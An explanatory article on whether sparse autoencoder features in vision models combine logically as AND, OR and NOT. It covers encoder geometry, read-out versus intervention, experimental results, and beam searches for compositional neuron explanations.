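# Do sparse autoencoder features in vision models combine as AND, OR and NOT?

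## Sparse autoencoders and three meanings of logical composition

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to study what the larger one represents. It converts the numbers at one of the larger network's layers into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, then reconstructs the original numbers from that list. Many entries correspond to something people have a word for, such as a colour, a texture or a part of an animal. Researchers first used SAEs widely on language models, and since about 2024 they have also trained them on vision models.

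An SAE entry that tracks "red" resembles a statement that can be true or false of a picture, so such entries might also combine like statements, with AND, OR and NOT. People often mean different things by this kind of combination, and an SAE can do well on one of them and badly on another. Distinguishing them requires some definitions.

### From pixels to directions

Most of these image models are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches of fixed size, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Into the Rabbit Hull*). In each layer, an attention step mixes information between the vectors, and then a feedforward step processes each vector separately. The model also carries one extra vector, the class token or CLS, which summarizes the whole image rather than any one patch.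 *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used a version of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, that divides each image into a 14 × 14 grid, so each layer holds 196 patch vectors and one CLS vector. Each vector is 768 numbers long. Each of the 768 positions is a neuron, and the number in it is that neuron's activation.

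Most neurons don't have a single meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds strongly to both cellphones and rulers. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns overlap. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Concepts represented along these directions interfere little as long as only a few are present at a time.

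From this comes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts are directions in activation space. Fel and colleagues state it as a condition on an activation vector a:

a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

Here the d's are directions of length one, and each z is the amount of its direction present. There must be far more directions than dimensions, any two directions must be nearly perpendicular, and only a few z's may be nonzero. A patch that is red and striped would then contain some amount of a "red" direction plus some amount of a "striped" direction. The formula combines directions by addition and does not contain AND, OR or NOT, so someone has to construct them.

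It is unresolved how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak form is so loose that it is hard to refute. Fel and colleagues found that the directions in DINOv2, an image model Meta trained without labels, are more clustered than the hypothesis predicts. They suggest that concepts may instead be bounded regions around typical examples. Researchers using SAEs take the weak form as a working assumption.

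### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to recover the directions and their amounts from the activations alone. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) use in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, written here with shorter symbols, it does three things to an activation vector x:

h = E(x − b) + c

z = ReLU(h)

x̂ = Dz + b

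The encoder matrix E gives every entry of the code a score, with b and c as learned offsets. ReLU keeps the positive scores and sets the negative ones to zero. The result z is the sparse code, and one entry of it is a latent (many papers say "feature", and some say "neuron"). The decoder matrix D then rebuilds the vector. Each of its columns is the direction that belongs to one latent, so x̂ is a sum of directions of just the kind the hypothesis describes. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small:

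loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of all the latents and so pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually report a code's sparsity as its L0, the number of nonzero latents.

A Top-K SAE keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty term to make it sparse. Researchers choose the number of latents in an SAE, called its dictionary size, before training. Lim and colleagues used 49,152 latents, or 64 for every neuron. Fel and colleagues used 32,000, of which about eight were active on any one patch.

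Nothing in the loss refers to redness or squareness. Training favors latents that help reconstruct the activations sparsely, so a match between a latent and a human word is an empirical finding. The loss also ignores which patches are next to each other. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) shows that shuffling an image's patches leaves the loss unchanged. The paper connects this with a common defect in vision SAEs, in which a latent's activation map has holes inside the object it should cover and other latents fill them. If the "red" latent has a hole in the middle of a red square, then "red and square", evaluated patch by patch, is false there.

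### What vision SAEs have found

By late 2026 researchers had trained SAEs on most kinds of vision model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) covered DINOv2, CLIP, the older convolutional network ResNet, the image-and-text model LLaVA and the text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Pach and colleagues added three image encoders, SigLIP, AIMv2 and WebSSL. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) covered the video model V-JEPA 2, and *D-Scope* (2026) covered diffusion transformers, which generate images. A more specialised example is the SAE with 8,192 latents in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

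In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) give the broadest catalogue of what the latents respond to. They trained Top-K SAEs on every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled images, and annotated about 6,600 latents by hand. Latents in early layers responded to colours, lines and corners, and those in later layers to parts and whole objects. One latent in the middle of the network responded to the foreheads of many different animals. Sixteen people from outside the field rated a mix of latents and neurons without knowing which was which, and found the latents easier to interpret at every layer. In CLIP, Lim and colleagues found latents for yellow, nets, hens and the printed word MILK. In a late layer of DINOv2, Olson and colleagues counted 90 latents that each exactly matched a group of ImageNet classes, such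 as whales, warships or woodwind instruments.

So the raw material for a logic of colours, shapes and objects exists, at least by name. The names need some care, though.

### Names and thresholds

Training gives each latent an index but no label. The standard way to name a latent is to run a large set of images through the model and look for what the images that activate it most have in common. For latent 3067 of the SAE in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), the top images showed birds of several species, all with a white throat and black eyes. Because both properties appear in all of these images, we cannot tell from them whether the latent stands for the throat, the eyes, or both together.

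Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested how well a latent's top images predict what else activates it. They showed a language model the top images and then two new, similar-looking images, and asked which of the two activated the latent more. Guessing would be right half the time. For SAEs on DINOv3 and a set of bird photographs, the top images brought accuracy to 66.3 per cent. Adding images with low activation raised it to 73.0 per cent, and adding pictures of what changes when the latent is turned up or down raised it to 74.8. Top images can also mislead. Stevens and colleagues found a DINOv2 latent that fired on pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), interpreting latents from their top images suits only those that respond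 to a definite spot in the image. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, instead feed the vision model a blank white image, turn the latent up and have a language model describe the vision model's altered output.

Once a latent has a name, a threshold turns it into a true-or-false statement. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, say a latent fires when its activation is above zero. Lim and colleagues use a small positive threshold instead, and count the patches on which a latent fires to get a value for the whole image. Both methods discard the strength of the activation. Klotz and colleagues do this on purpose, because they would not consider a latent cleanly separated if it meant one thing when weakly active and another when strongly active.

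Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, take the same step with sets, identifying a latent with the set of inputs on which it fires. They also point out that a latent in a ReLU SAE fires whenever its own score is positive, whereas a latent in a Top-K SAE can have a positive score and still stay at zero because k others scored higher. An inactive "red" latent in a Top-K SAE may therefore mean that the image contains no red, or only that it contains many other things, so "not red" is riskier to infer from the code than "red".

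With statements in hand, the logical operations are the ordinary ones:

| red | square | red AND square | red OR square | NOT red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

### Read-out, storage and intervention

Suppose we have eight pictures, each with a single shape on a white background: two red squares, two red circles, two blue squares and two blue circles. The SAE has one latent that fires on the four red shapes and another that fires on the four squares.

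**Read-out** is the question of whether a formula over several latents picks out the compound attribute. Here the formula "red" AND "square" does, because the two latents fire together on the two red squares and nowhere else.

With real latents the match is seldom perfect, so researchers score it. Two scores are common, and both compare the images on which a latent or formula fires with the images that have the attribute:

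F1 = 2 × overlap / (number firing + number with the attribute)

IoU = overlap / number in either group

IoU is short for "intersection over union". Suppose we use the "red" latent alone to detect red squares. It fires on four images, including the only two red squares, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67 and IoU is 2 / 4 = 0.5. The AND of both latents scores 1 on each measure. F1 and IoU always rank candidates in the same order, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), but F1 is higher for any partial match.

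F1 and IoU both penalize a description for being too broad or too narrow, whereas checking only the top images can miss a description that is too broad. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe a neuron that fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "animal" looks perfect if only the images on which the neuron fires are checked. But its IoU is only 0.5, because it also fits the other three images, while the correct label "pet" scores 1. They also tested 18 scores by deleting correct labels or adding false ones, and F1 and IoU were among the five that reliably changed.

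There is evidence that combining latents with AND helps read-out. Zhang and colleagues used a ReLU SAE to identify the tench, a freshwater fish, among DINOv3 embeddings of ten ImageNet classes. The best single latent reached an F1 of 0.446, and requiring five latents to fire together raised it to 0.768. Although the target was an object class rather than a compound such as "red square", the operation is the same.

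A latent can still score high on a fixed set of images without tracking the intended attribute. If all the red things in the set were shiny, a "shiny" latent would score as well as a "red" one. Klotz and colleagues therefore also edited bird photographs to change a single attribute and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. For Top-K SAEs on CLIP, larger dictionaries matched the human labels better, up to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edits peaked at a smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply.

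**Storage** means that a single latent stands for the formula. In the eight pictures, one latent may fire on everything with corners and another on everything blue. If no latent fires on exactly the two red squares, the SAE has no composed latent for "red square", and storage fails even though read-out was perfect. The researcher computed the AND in the analysis, outside the SAE. Storage also depends on the dictionary. A second SAE with more latents, trained on the same vision model, might well contain a "red square" latent.

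The same distinction applies to OR and NOT. When feature splitting has spread one attribute over several more specific latents, an OR across them can recover the attribute in read-out without any single latent storing it. "Not red" can be read from an inactive "red" latent. This differs from encoded absence, where adding the concept to the input lowers a unit's activation.

Zhang and colleagues report a case of read-out without storage, though in SAEs for a language model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. In the SAEs they examined, no single latent represented "begins with a space and has a capital letter". The best match was the overlap of two latents.

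**Intervention** is the question whether editing two latents has the joint effect that their separate effects predict. The usual recipe is the one Stevens and colleagues set out. Encode the activation vector x and rebuild it as x̂. Keep the error e = x − x̂, which is the part the SAE failed to capture. Change the chosen latents, decode again, add e back in, and let the rest of the model run on the result. Because the decoder is linear, everything but the edit cancels out. Raising the "red" latent by α and the "square" latent by β gives

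x′ = x + α·d_red + β·d_square

Two edits always add exactly at the edited layer. But most of the effects people care about occur in later layers, where attention and feedforward processing are not linear.

Suppose two classifiers read the model's final output for one of the blue circles, one scoring "red" and the other "square" from 0 to 1. Both scores start at 0.1. Raising the "red" latent alone lifts the red score to 0.9 and leaves the square score unchanged, and raising the "square" latent alone does the reverse. Based on these separate effects, raising both latents should bring both scores to 0.9. If the result is 0.9 for red and 0.3 for square, composition fails under intervention. This does not change the read-out result, which was perfect on the eight unedited pictures.

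These numbers are made up, but the problem occurs in real models. Even editing a single latent does not always have the intended effect. When Gu and colleagues edited individual patch latents, the latent moved in the intended direction 64.4 per cent of the time. For latents of the summary vector, which they steered through groups of patch latents, the figure was 87.0 per cent. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that simply adding sets of latents together in a vision-language model did not produce the combined behaviour. The paper's hypothesis is that active features compete with each other, and that a true AND would need a gate that amplifies one feature only when its partner is also active.

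Earlier work on single concepts also separated reading from editing. According to Lee and colleagues, Park and co-workers divided the linear representation hypothesis into three claims in 2024: that all instances of a concept's change, such as "king" to "queen", lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can modify it. Park and co-workers proved that a suitable choice of inner product unifies these claims. Their proof applies to one concept at a time in the last layer of a language model. It does not cover a formula over two latents in the middle of a vision transformer, where read-out, storage and intervention each need separate evidence.

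## Which logical combinations the encoder's geometry allows

A latent in a ReLU SAE fires when its score, a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries plus an offset, is above zero. The points where the score equals zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in 768. The latent fires everywhere on one side of this boundary and nowhere on the other, so it fires on a half-space. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that a ReLU SAE therefore relies on a flat boundary being able to separate each concept in the larger model from all the others. Only some logical combinations can be separated this way.

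### Four points and one boundary

Suppose a model represents redness as r and squareness as s, each either 0 or 1. Every image is then at one of four points: (0, 0) for a blue circle, (1, 0) for a red circle, (0, 1) for a blue square and (1, 1) for a red square. Each row of this table is one ReLU latent.

| Combination | Fires when | Blue circle | Red circle | Blue square | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
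| red AND square | r + s > 1.5 | no | no | no | yes |
| red OR square | r + s > 0.5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| NOT red | r < 0.5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| red AND NOT square | r − s > 0.5 | no | yes | no | no |

AND and OR use the same weights and differ only in the offset. NOT reverses the sign of a weight. In a real model, r and s would not be single entries of the activation vector, but the same construction works because the latent's encoder row can add a direction that measures redness to one that measures squareness. It also extends to more attributes. For an AND of n attributes, the sum of their values has to exceed n − 0.5.

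Because real attributes come in degrees, a single AND latent can fire even when one attribute is missing. An intensely red circle with redness r = 1.6 and squareness s = 0 passes the threshold of 1.5, because its extra redness makes up for the missing squareness. Requiring two separate latents to fire, one at r > 0.5 and the other at s > 0.5, avoids this problem.

One boundary can produce fourteen of the sixteen ways to mark four points as true or false. The exceptions are "exactly one of the two", called exclusive or (XOR), and its opposite, "both or neither". Because the score is a weighted sum plus an offset, the scores at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same total as the scores at (0, 0) and (1, 1). XOR requires the first two scores to be positive and the last two to be zero or negative, so the totals can't match.

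A read-out can recover XOR from two latents by checking whether both fire, although neither latent encodes XOR alone. One latent fires when r + s > 0.5 ("at least one") and the other when r + s < 1.5 ("not both"). Both fire on the red circle and the blue square, but only one fires on the red square or the blue circle.

### When green lies between red and blue

Adding latents doesn't always help. Suppose a model places hue on a straight line, with red at 0, green at 0.5 and blue at 1, and we want to pick out "red or blue", which among these three colours means "not green". A ReLU latent that fires on both red and blue has a positive score at each end of the line. Its score at green is the average of those two, so it is also positive and the latent fires on green too. This is true of every latent that fires on both red and blue, so requiring several of them to fire together still doesn't exclude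 green.

The reverse problem is easy. A latent firing above 0.25 and another firing below 0.75 isolate green between them.

A researcher can still recover "red or blue" by applying OR or NOT outside the SAE. They can accept an image if either a latent for hues below 0.25 or a latent for hues above 0.75 fires. They can also use the two latents that together isolate green, and accept an image if at least one of them doesn't fire. But the decoder multiplies an inactive latent's direction by zero, so the latent adds nothing to the reconstruction and the NOT exists only in the researcher's formula. If the vision model has a direction that means "no green here", some latent has to fire to reconstruct it.

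### The general conditions

Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of these two examples. Let C be the set of activation vectors that have an attribute, and D the set of all other activation vectors in the data. The convex hull of a set, written Conv, contains every weighted average of its points. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A latent, or a group of latents firing together, separates C from D if it fires on all of C and on none of D. For bounded data and finitely many attributes, the conditions are:

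One latent can separate C from D if and only if Conv(C) ∩ cl Conv(D) = ∅ (Theorem 4.2).

Some finite group of latents can separate C from D if and only if Conv(C) ∩ cl D = ∅ (Theorem 4.4).

Here cl adds a set's boundary points, which makes no difference for a finite sample of images. One latent is enough when the convex hulls of the examples and the non-examples don't touch. A group of latents is enough under the weaker condition that no non-example lies inside the hull of the examples.

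Half of the proof of Theorem 4.4 is the averaging argument from the hue line, which shows that latents that fire on all of C also fire on every weighted average of points in C. The other half uses the fact that a flat boundary always fits between the hull and any non-example outside it, and that a possible latent has that boundary. Finitely many such latents together exclude all the non-examples, and each fires on all of C.

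In the XOR example, the hull of the two examples and the hull of the two non-examples are the diagonals of a square. The diagonals cross, so a single latent fails. A group of latents succeeds because neither non-example lies on the examples' diagonal. On the hue line, the hull of red and blue is the whole line, which contains green, so both conditions fail.

Groups also let a dictionary cover more attributes. If every attribute has its own distinct group of at most m latents from a dictionary of d, then by Theorem 4.8 the number of attributes n satisfies

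n ≤ (d choose 1) + (d choose 2) + … + (d choose m)

Ten latents can label 10 attributes singly, 55 if pairs are also allowed, and 175 if triples are too. Labelling a million attributes would take a million latents singly, but only 1,414 if pairs are also allowed. But this bound only counts the available labels. The latents in many of these groups may never fire together, or may do so only on patterns no one would recognise.

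All three theorems are about what an SAE could represent. In Theorems 4.2 and 4.4, the boundaries can be placed anywhere, whereas a real SAE learns them in training. The first two theorems also cover only the inputs in the data. Enclosing a region tightly on all sides is harder, because ReLU latents have flat boundaries and the region may be round. For a smooth convex region in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues show that m well-placed latents can reduce the error at a rate of m^(−2/(r−1)). In 17 dimensions, halving that guaranteed error takes 256 times as many latents.

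How restrictive the convexity condition is depends on the shapes of real concepts. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) found in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that concept regions were approximately convex in networks for images, medical images, audio, text and human activity, and that fine-tuning generally made class regions more convex. This suggests that an ordinary class such as "fish" may meet the condition, but it is weaker evidence for "red or blue", which joins two regions that may have other colours between them.

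### Why Top-K latents escape the limit

Top-K latents compete for k places, so whether one of them fires depends on the others' scores as well as its own. Zhang and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of what this makes possible. Rescaled to the hue line, it has three latents, of which two may fire at a time:

| Latent | Score at hue h | Red (h = 0) | Green (h = 0.5) | Blue (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
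| A | 1 | 1, fires | 1, silent | 1, fires |
| B | 4h | 0, silent | 2, fires | 4, fires |
| C | 4 − 4h | 4, fires | 2, fires | 0, silent |

Latent A fires on red and blue but not on green, a pattern that no group of jointly firing ReLU latents can produce. A's own score is the same for every hue, but it does not fire on green because B and C both score higher there. Anyone who examined only A's encoder weights would conclude that it has nothing to do with colour.

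The boundaries here are still flat. *SplInterp* (2025) proves that in a Top-K SAE, the inputs that share one exact set of active latents always form a convex region. A fires in two such regions, with C below 0.25 and with B above 0.75. The inputs that activate A are the union of these regions, and a union of convex regions can have a gap in the middle, as this one does between 0.25 and 0.75.

Competition can also stop a latent from firing on true cases as easily as on false ones. Since at most k latents fire on any input, an AND of more than k latents is never true. A fixed k also suits some concepts better than others. Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters of points that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, and a Top-K SAE explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions that cluster varied in.

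The extra freedom doesn't guarantee a good latent either. In another test, on two-dimensional clusters, Hindupur and colleagues found that ReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 when a straight line could separate the cluster from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 when no line could. Top-K latents did somewhat poorly in both cases. The paper also introduces SpaDE, an SAE whose latents compete on their distance from learned points in activation space, so one latent can enclose a cluster. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 in both cases. On DINOv2 activations for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, individual SpaDE latents also matched tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump perfectly.

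### What trained SAEs achieve

Zhang and colleagues tested how far trained SAEs use these possibilities. They used labels to choose latents, required the chosen latents to fire together, and computed F1 on test data. In their synthetic data, clusters of points represented concepts, and the clusters were separate in one version and partly overlapping in another. For real data, they used DINOv3 embeddings of Imagenette and text embeddings of sentences from Yelp reviews, labelled with one to five stars. The table shows the tench result mentioned earlier alongside some of their other results, each from a single SAE. For the synthetic data, they reported the best of ten training runs.

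| Target | SAE | F1, best single latent | F1, several latents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster at the edge | ReLU | 0.475 | 0.996 (three) |
| Cluster surrounded by others | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 (seven) |
| Cluster surrounded by others | Top-K | 0.441 | 0.958 (three) |
| Cluster overlapping one other | ReLU | 0.710 | 0.928 (four) |
| Cluster overlapping three others | ReLU | 0.283 | 0.626 (five) |
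| Tench (images) | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 (five) |
| One-star sentences (text) | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 (three) |

The surrounded cluster behaves as Theorem 4.4 predicts. No single boundary can separate it from its neighbours, but each latent excludes some of them. The cluster at the edge, in the first row, needs only one boundary, and a single ReLU latent in another dictionary matched it perfectly. This SAE had not learned that boundary, so it needed three poorly placed latents instead of one well-placed one. Needing several latents is therefore not evidence that a concept has a complicated shape.

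Real images of tench show the same thing. A linear classifier trained with labels separates tench from the other nine classes with an error of about 0.00001, so a nearly perfect single boundary exists. The best single ReLU latent in this dictionary, which had 16 latents per input dimension, had a much higher error. On the overlapping clusters, boundaries that Zhang and colleagues placed by hand reached a weighted error of 0.0142. The best trained ReLU SAE reached 0.0235 and stopped improving after three or four latents.

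Adding latents to an AND can also make it worse, because each one removes some true positives along with the false positives. In very sparse SAEs, latents tend to cover different parts of a concept, so requiring two at once misses much of it, and F1 usually falls as soon as the second latent is added. In SAEs with more active latents per input, the latents are broader and overlap more, so F1 may rise and then fall, or climb slowly over many latents. For Imagenette and Yelp, the rank correlation between the number of active latents per input and the number of latents in the best AND was between 0.76 and 0.82. At similar sparsity, wider ReLU dictionaries tended to need fewer latents in the AND.

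Whether combining latents helped also depended on the SAE architecture. Among ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts (Imagenette's ten classes and Yelp's five ratings) got their best score from several latents. Across both architectures, however, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single Top-K latent, which reached 0.98 for tench. This is probably because Top-K latents compete, as in the hue example, so one latent can use boundaries that its competitors provide. A good AND of ReLU latents therefore need not beat a single Top-K latent, and a Top-K latent with a simple name may depend on many others.

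Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs without any tench images, then looked for tench using latents learned from the other nine classes. The best combination of Top-K latents reached an F1 of 0.80. The best combination of ReLU latents reached 0.74, down from 0.87 when the training data included tench. Without tench in the training data, 94 per cent of what the ReLU combination picked out was tench, but it found only 61 per cent of the tench. This is good evidence that AND can identify something for which the SAE never learned a dedicated latent. However, tench is the easiest of the ten classes to separate, so other classes may do worse.

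These experiments show that joint firing can narrow down an object class, but not whether a latent for "red" and one for "square" would combine as neatly.

### Intersections and differences in a language model

The closest test of combining two latents comes from a language model. Zhang and colleagues studied 36 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, using 168,964 tokens (words and word fragments). They took 120 pairs of latents that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance. For each pair, they looked at the tokens on which both fired (A AND B) and the tokens on which only A fired (A AND NOT B). A language model wrote a short rule for each set, and a separate query applied the rule to new tokens.

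The rule reached an F1 above 0.7 for 31 per cent of the intersections, but for only 1 to 4 per cent of the differences. Almost none of the intersections matched an existing latent, so they read out something the SAE did not store. For example, one latent fired on names from the ancient world, such as Mesopotamia and Hadrian, and another fired on words meaning old or outdated. Both fired on "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity".

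Of the 37 intersections with good rules, a language model judged 14 to be straightforward conjunctions like this one and another 16 to capture part of what the two latents shared. In the remaining seven, the overlap was coherent, but the language model found nothing in common between the latents. For example, a latent for forms of "add" and a latent for verbs of sorting overlapped on verbs such as "insert" and "delete". Six of the 120 intersections had no pattern that the language model could describe, even though their latents often fired together.

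In a ReLU SAE, "A fires and B doesn't" is the overlap of two half-spaces, just like A AND B, so the geometry doesn't explain the poor results for differences. In most pairs, the shared tokens were the most typical cases of both latents, so the differences contained a mixture of marginal cases. The choice of pairs probably contributed, since latents that fire together unusually often are likely to share their core meaning. "Red" and "square" needn't share a core meaning, so "red AND NOT square" could give better results than these pairs did.

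Combinations defined by people were harder. For a leading space with a capital letter, which no single latent represented, the overlap of two latents reached an F1 above 0.7 in 36 per cent of the SAEs. For a first letter combined with a leading space or a capital, the overlap exceeded 0.7 in 7.3 per cent of cases. An overlap's F1 depended almost entirely on the F1 of the worse of its two latents (rank correlation 0.97). If the same holds in vision, combining an excellent "red" latent with a poor "square" latent will detect red squares poorly.

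### Hue and other continuous attributes

The straight hue line is a simplification. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) computed average image embeddings for 100 hues in three vision-language models, without using an SAE. The hues formed a closed ring, warped so that the greens bunched together, and its shape was very similar in all three models. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) found graded, human-like colour structure in the early representations of all eleven image encoders it compared. Models trained to fill in hidden parts of images preserved this structure most consistently in later layers.

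Arranging the hues in a ring instead of a line changes which combinations are possible. If red, green and blue sit at equal distances around a perfect circle, a straight boundary can separate green from the other two, so a single ReLU latent can fire on "red or blue", which was impossible on the line. Separating one pair of opposite hues, such as red and cyan, from another, such as yellow-green and violet, is the XOR problem again and takes two latents. With enough latents firing together, any selection of separate hues on a perfect circle can be isolated, because no point on a circle lies on a straight line between two others. The real ring is warped, which leaves less room for a boundary between two greens.

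A flat boundary cuts a circle into two arcs, so a latent trained on a ring of hues fires on a stretch of neighbouring hues. With more latents, each can cover a shorter stretch. In a toy experiment with points on a circle, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) compared SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents and found that covering the circle with more, narrower latents slightly lowered the loss. Training can therefore favour many latents that each cover part of the hue range, even when a few could describe all of it.

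Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this tiling. In the alternative, which they call capture, the same small group of latents together represent every value, and their strengths change smoothly from one value to the next. They first trained Top-K SAEs on synthetic mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Capture was best when about four latents were active per input. When fewer were active, unrelated groups of latents covered different parts of a shape, and when more were active, many redundant latents fired at each point.

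They then examined five kinds of SAE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B and did not find compact capture in any of them. The SAEs spread attributes such as colour, temperature and dates over many partly redundant latents. Many latents responded to a stretch of neighbouring years, and some fired on years with the same last digit. If the years lay on a straight line, a ReLU latent that fired on two such years would also fire on every year between them. The model's representation of the years must therefore bend enough for one flat boundary to separate years with the same last digit from the years between them.

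Bhalla and colleagues did not test a vision SAE, so for images this is a prediction. If latents in a vision SAE also each cover only part of the hue range, one labeled "red" may cover only scarlet, while others cover crimson and brick red. "Red AND square" would miss most red squares if it used only the scarlet latent, so the formula would have to be (scarlet OR crimson OR brick red) AND square. The latents to include in that OR may also be hard to find. In Llama, latents for the same attribute did not reliably have similar decoder directions, and Bhalla and colleagues grouped them more successfully by how often they fired together or excluded one another.

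## How to test whether a feature follows a logical formula

Zhang and colleagues started with an attribute and looked for latents that pick it out together. A search can also start with a single unit of a vision model and look for a formula over human labels, such as "water and not blue", that describes where the unit is active. Such a formula is a claim about storage because it describes one unit. Researchers developed this kind of search for neurons, but applying it to SAE latents raises the same difficulties.

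### Searching for the best formula

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises types of scene. They used images from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have labelled the pixels with 1,105 concepts: scenes, objects, parts and colours. For each neuron, the search goes as follows:

1. Turn the neuron's activations into a mask. A convolutional neuron has one activation for each position in a coarse grid, so Mu and Andreas enlarge the grid to the size of the image. They then set a threshold that only 0.5 per cent of all pixels in the dataset exceed. Those pixels are the neuron's mask.
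2. Compare this mask with every concept. A concept's mask consists of the pixels with its label, and the score is the IoU of the two masks over the whole dataset.
3. Keep the ten best concepts and join each one to every other concept with AND, OR and AND NOT, pixel by pixel. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat step 3 until the formulas reach a chosen length, and report the best one.

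This procedure is a beam search, with a beam size of ten. For neuron 483 it produced "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Longer formulas fitted better, with the mean IoU rising from 0.059 for one concept to 0.099 for up to ten. For neuron 106, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula reached 0.17. It included tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields.

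Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 per cent fired for at least some unrelated ones. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 responded to a visual feature that the words in their formulas did not obviously share. One had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and seemed to detect vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. An OR in the formula may therefore stand in for a single unlabelled attribute. The remaining ten neurons had formulas of the form "A AND NOT B".

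Even the improved scores are low, since an IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an F1 of 0.18. This is partly because of the threshold. If a neuron's mask covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels and a concept covers 5 per cent, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even when the whole mask lies inside the concept. Removing part of the concept with AND NOT then raises the score because the concept gets smaller. A NOT in a fitted formula therefore doesn't show that the excluded concept inhibits the neuron.

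For SAE latents, the usual threshold of zero could replace the 0.5 per cent cut-off. Mu and Andreas used zero for a language model whose neurons had passed through a ReLU.

### Guaranteed optima and open vocabularies

A beam search can miss the best formula if that formula's first few concepts score poorly on their own. Scoring every formula is impractical, because 1,198 concepts and three connectives give more than 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) describes an algorithm that searches all of them without scoring each one. For every unfinished formula, the algorithm computes an upper and a lower bound on the IoU that the formula's extensions can reach. It discards the formula if the upper bound is below the best lower bound found so far.

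The bounds take little computation because most of the uncertainty comes from pixels with several labels. If a pixel has only one label, AND with a different concept always removes it, and OR always keeps it. On the most heavily labelled dataset, the algorithm calculated the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per neuron on average. It took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search.

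La Rosa and Gilpin used this algorithm to check how often beam search misses the optimal formula. It did so for 9 per cent of the neurons in a ResNet-18, 23 per cent in an AlexNet and 39 per cent in a DenseNet-161. The loss in score was small. Where the two methods disagreed in ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.073 for beam search and 0.077 for the optimal formula.

Two formulas can score about the same but differ in logic. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so no image could confirm this. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but excludes dining rooms only for flowers, which do appear there.

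The labels also limit which operators can appear. If every pixel has exactly one label, the AND of two different concepts is always empty and AND NOT removes nothing, so only OR can improve a formula.

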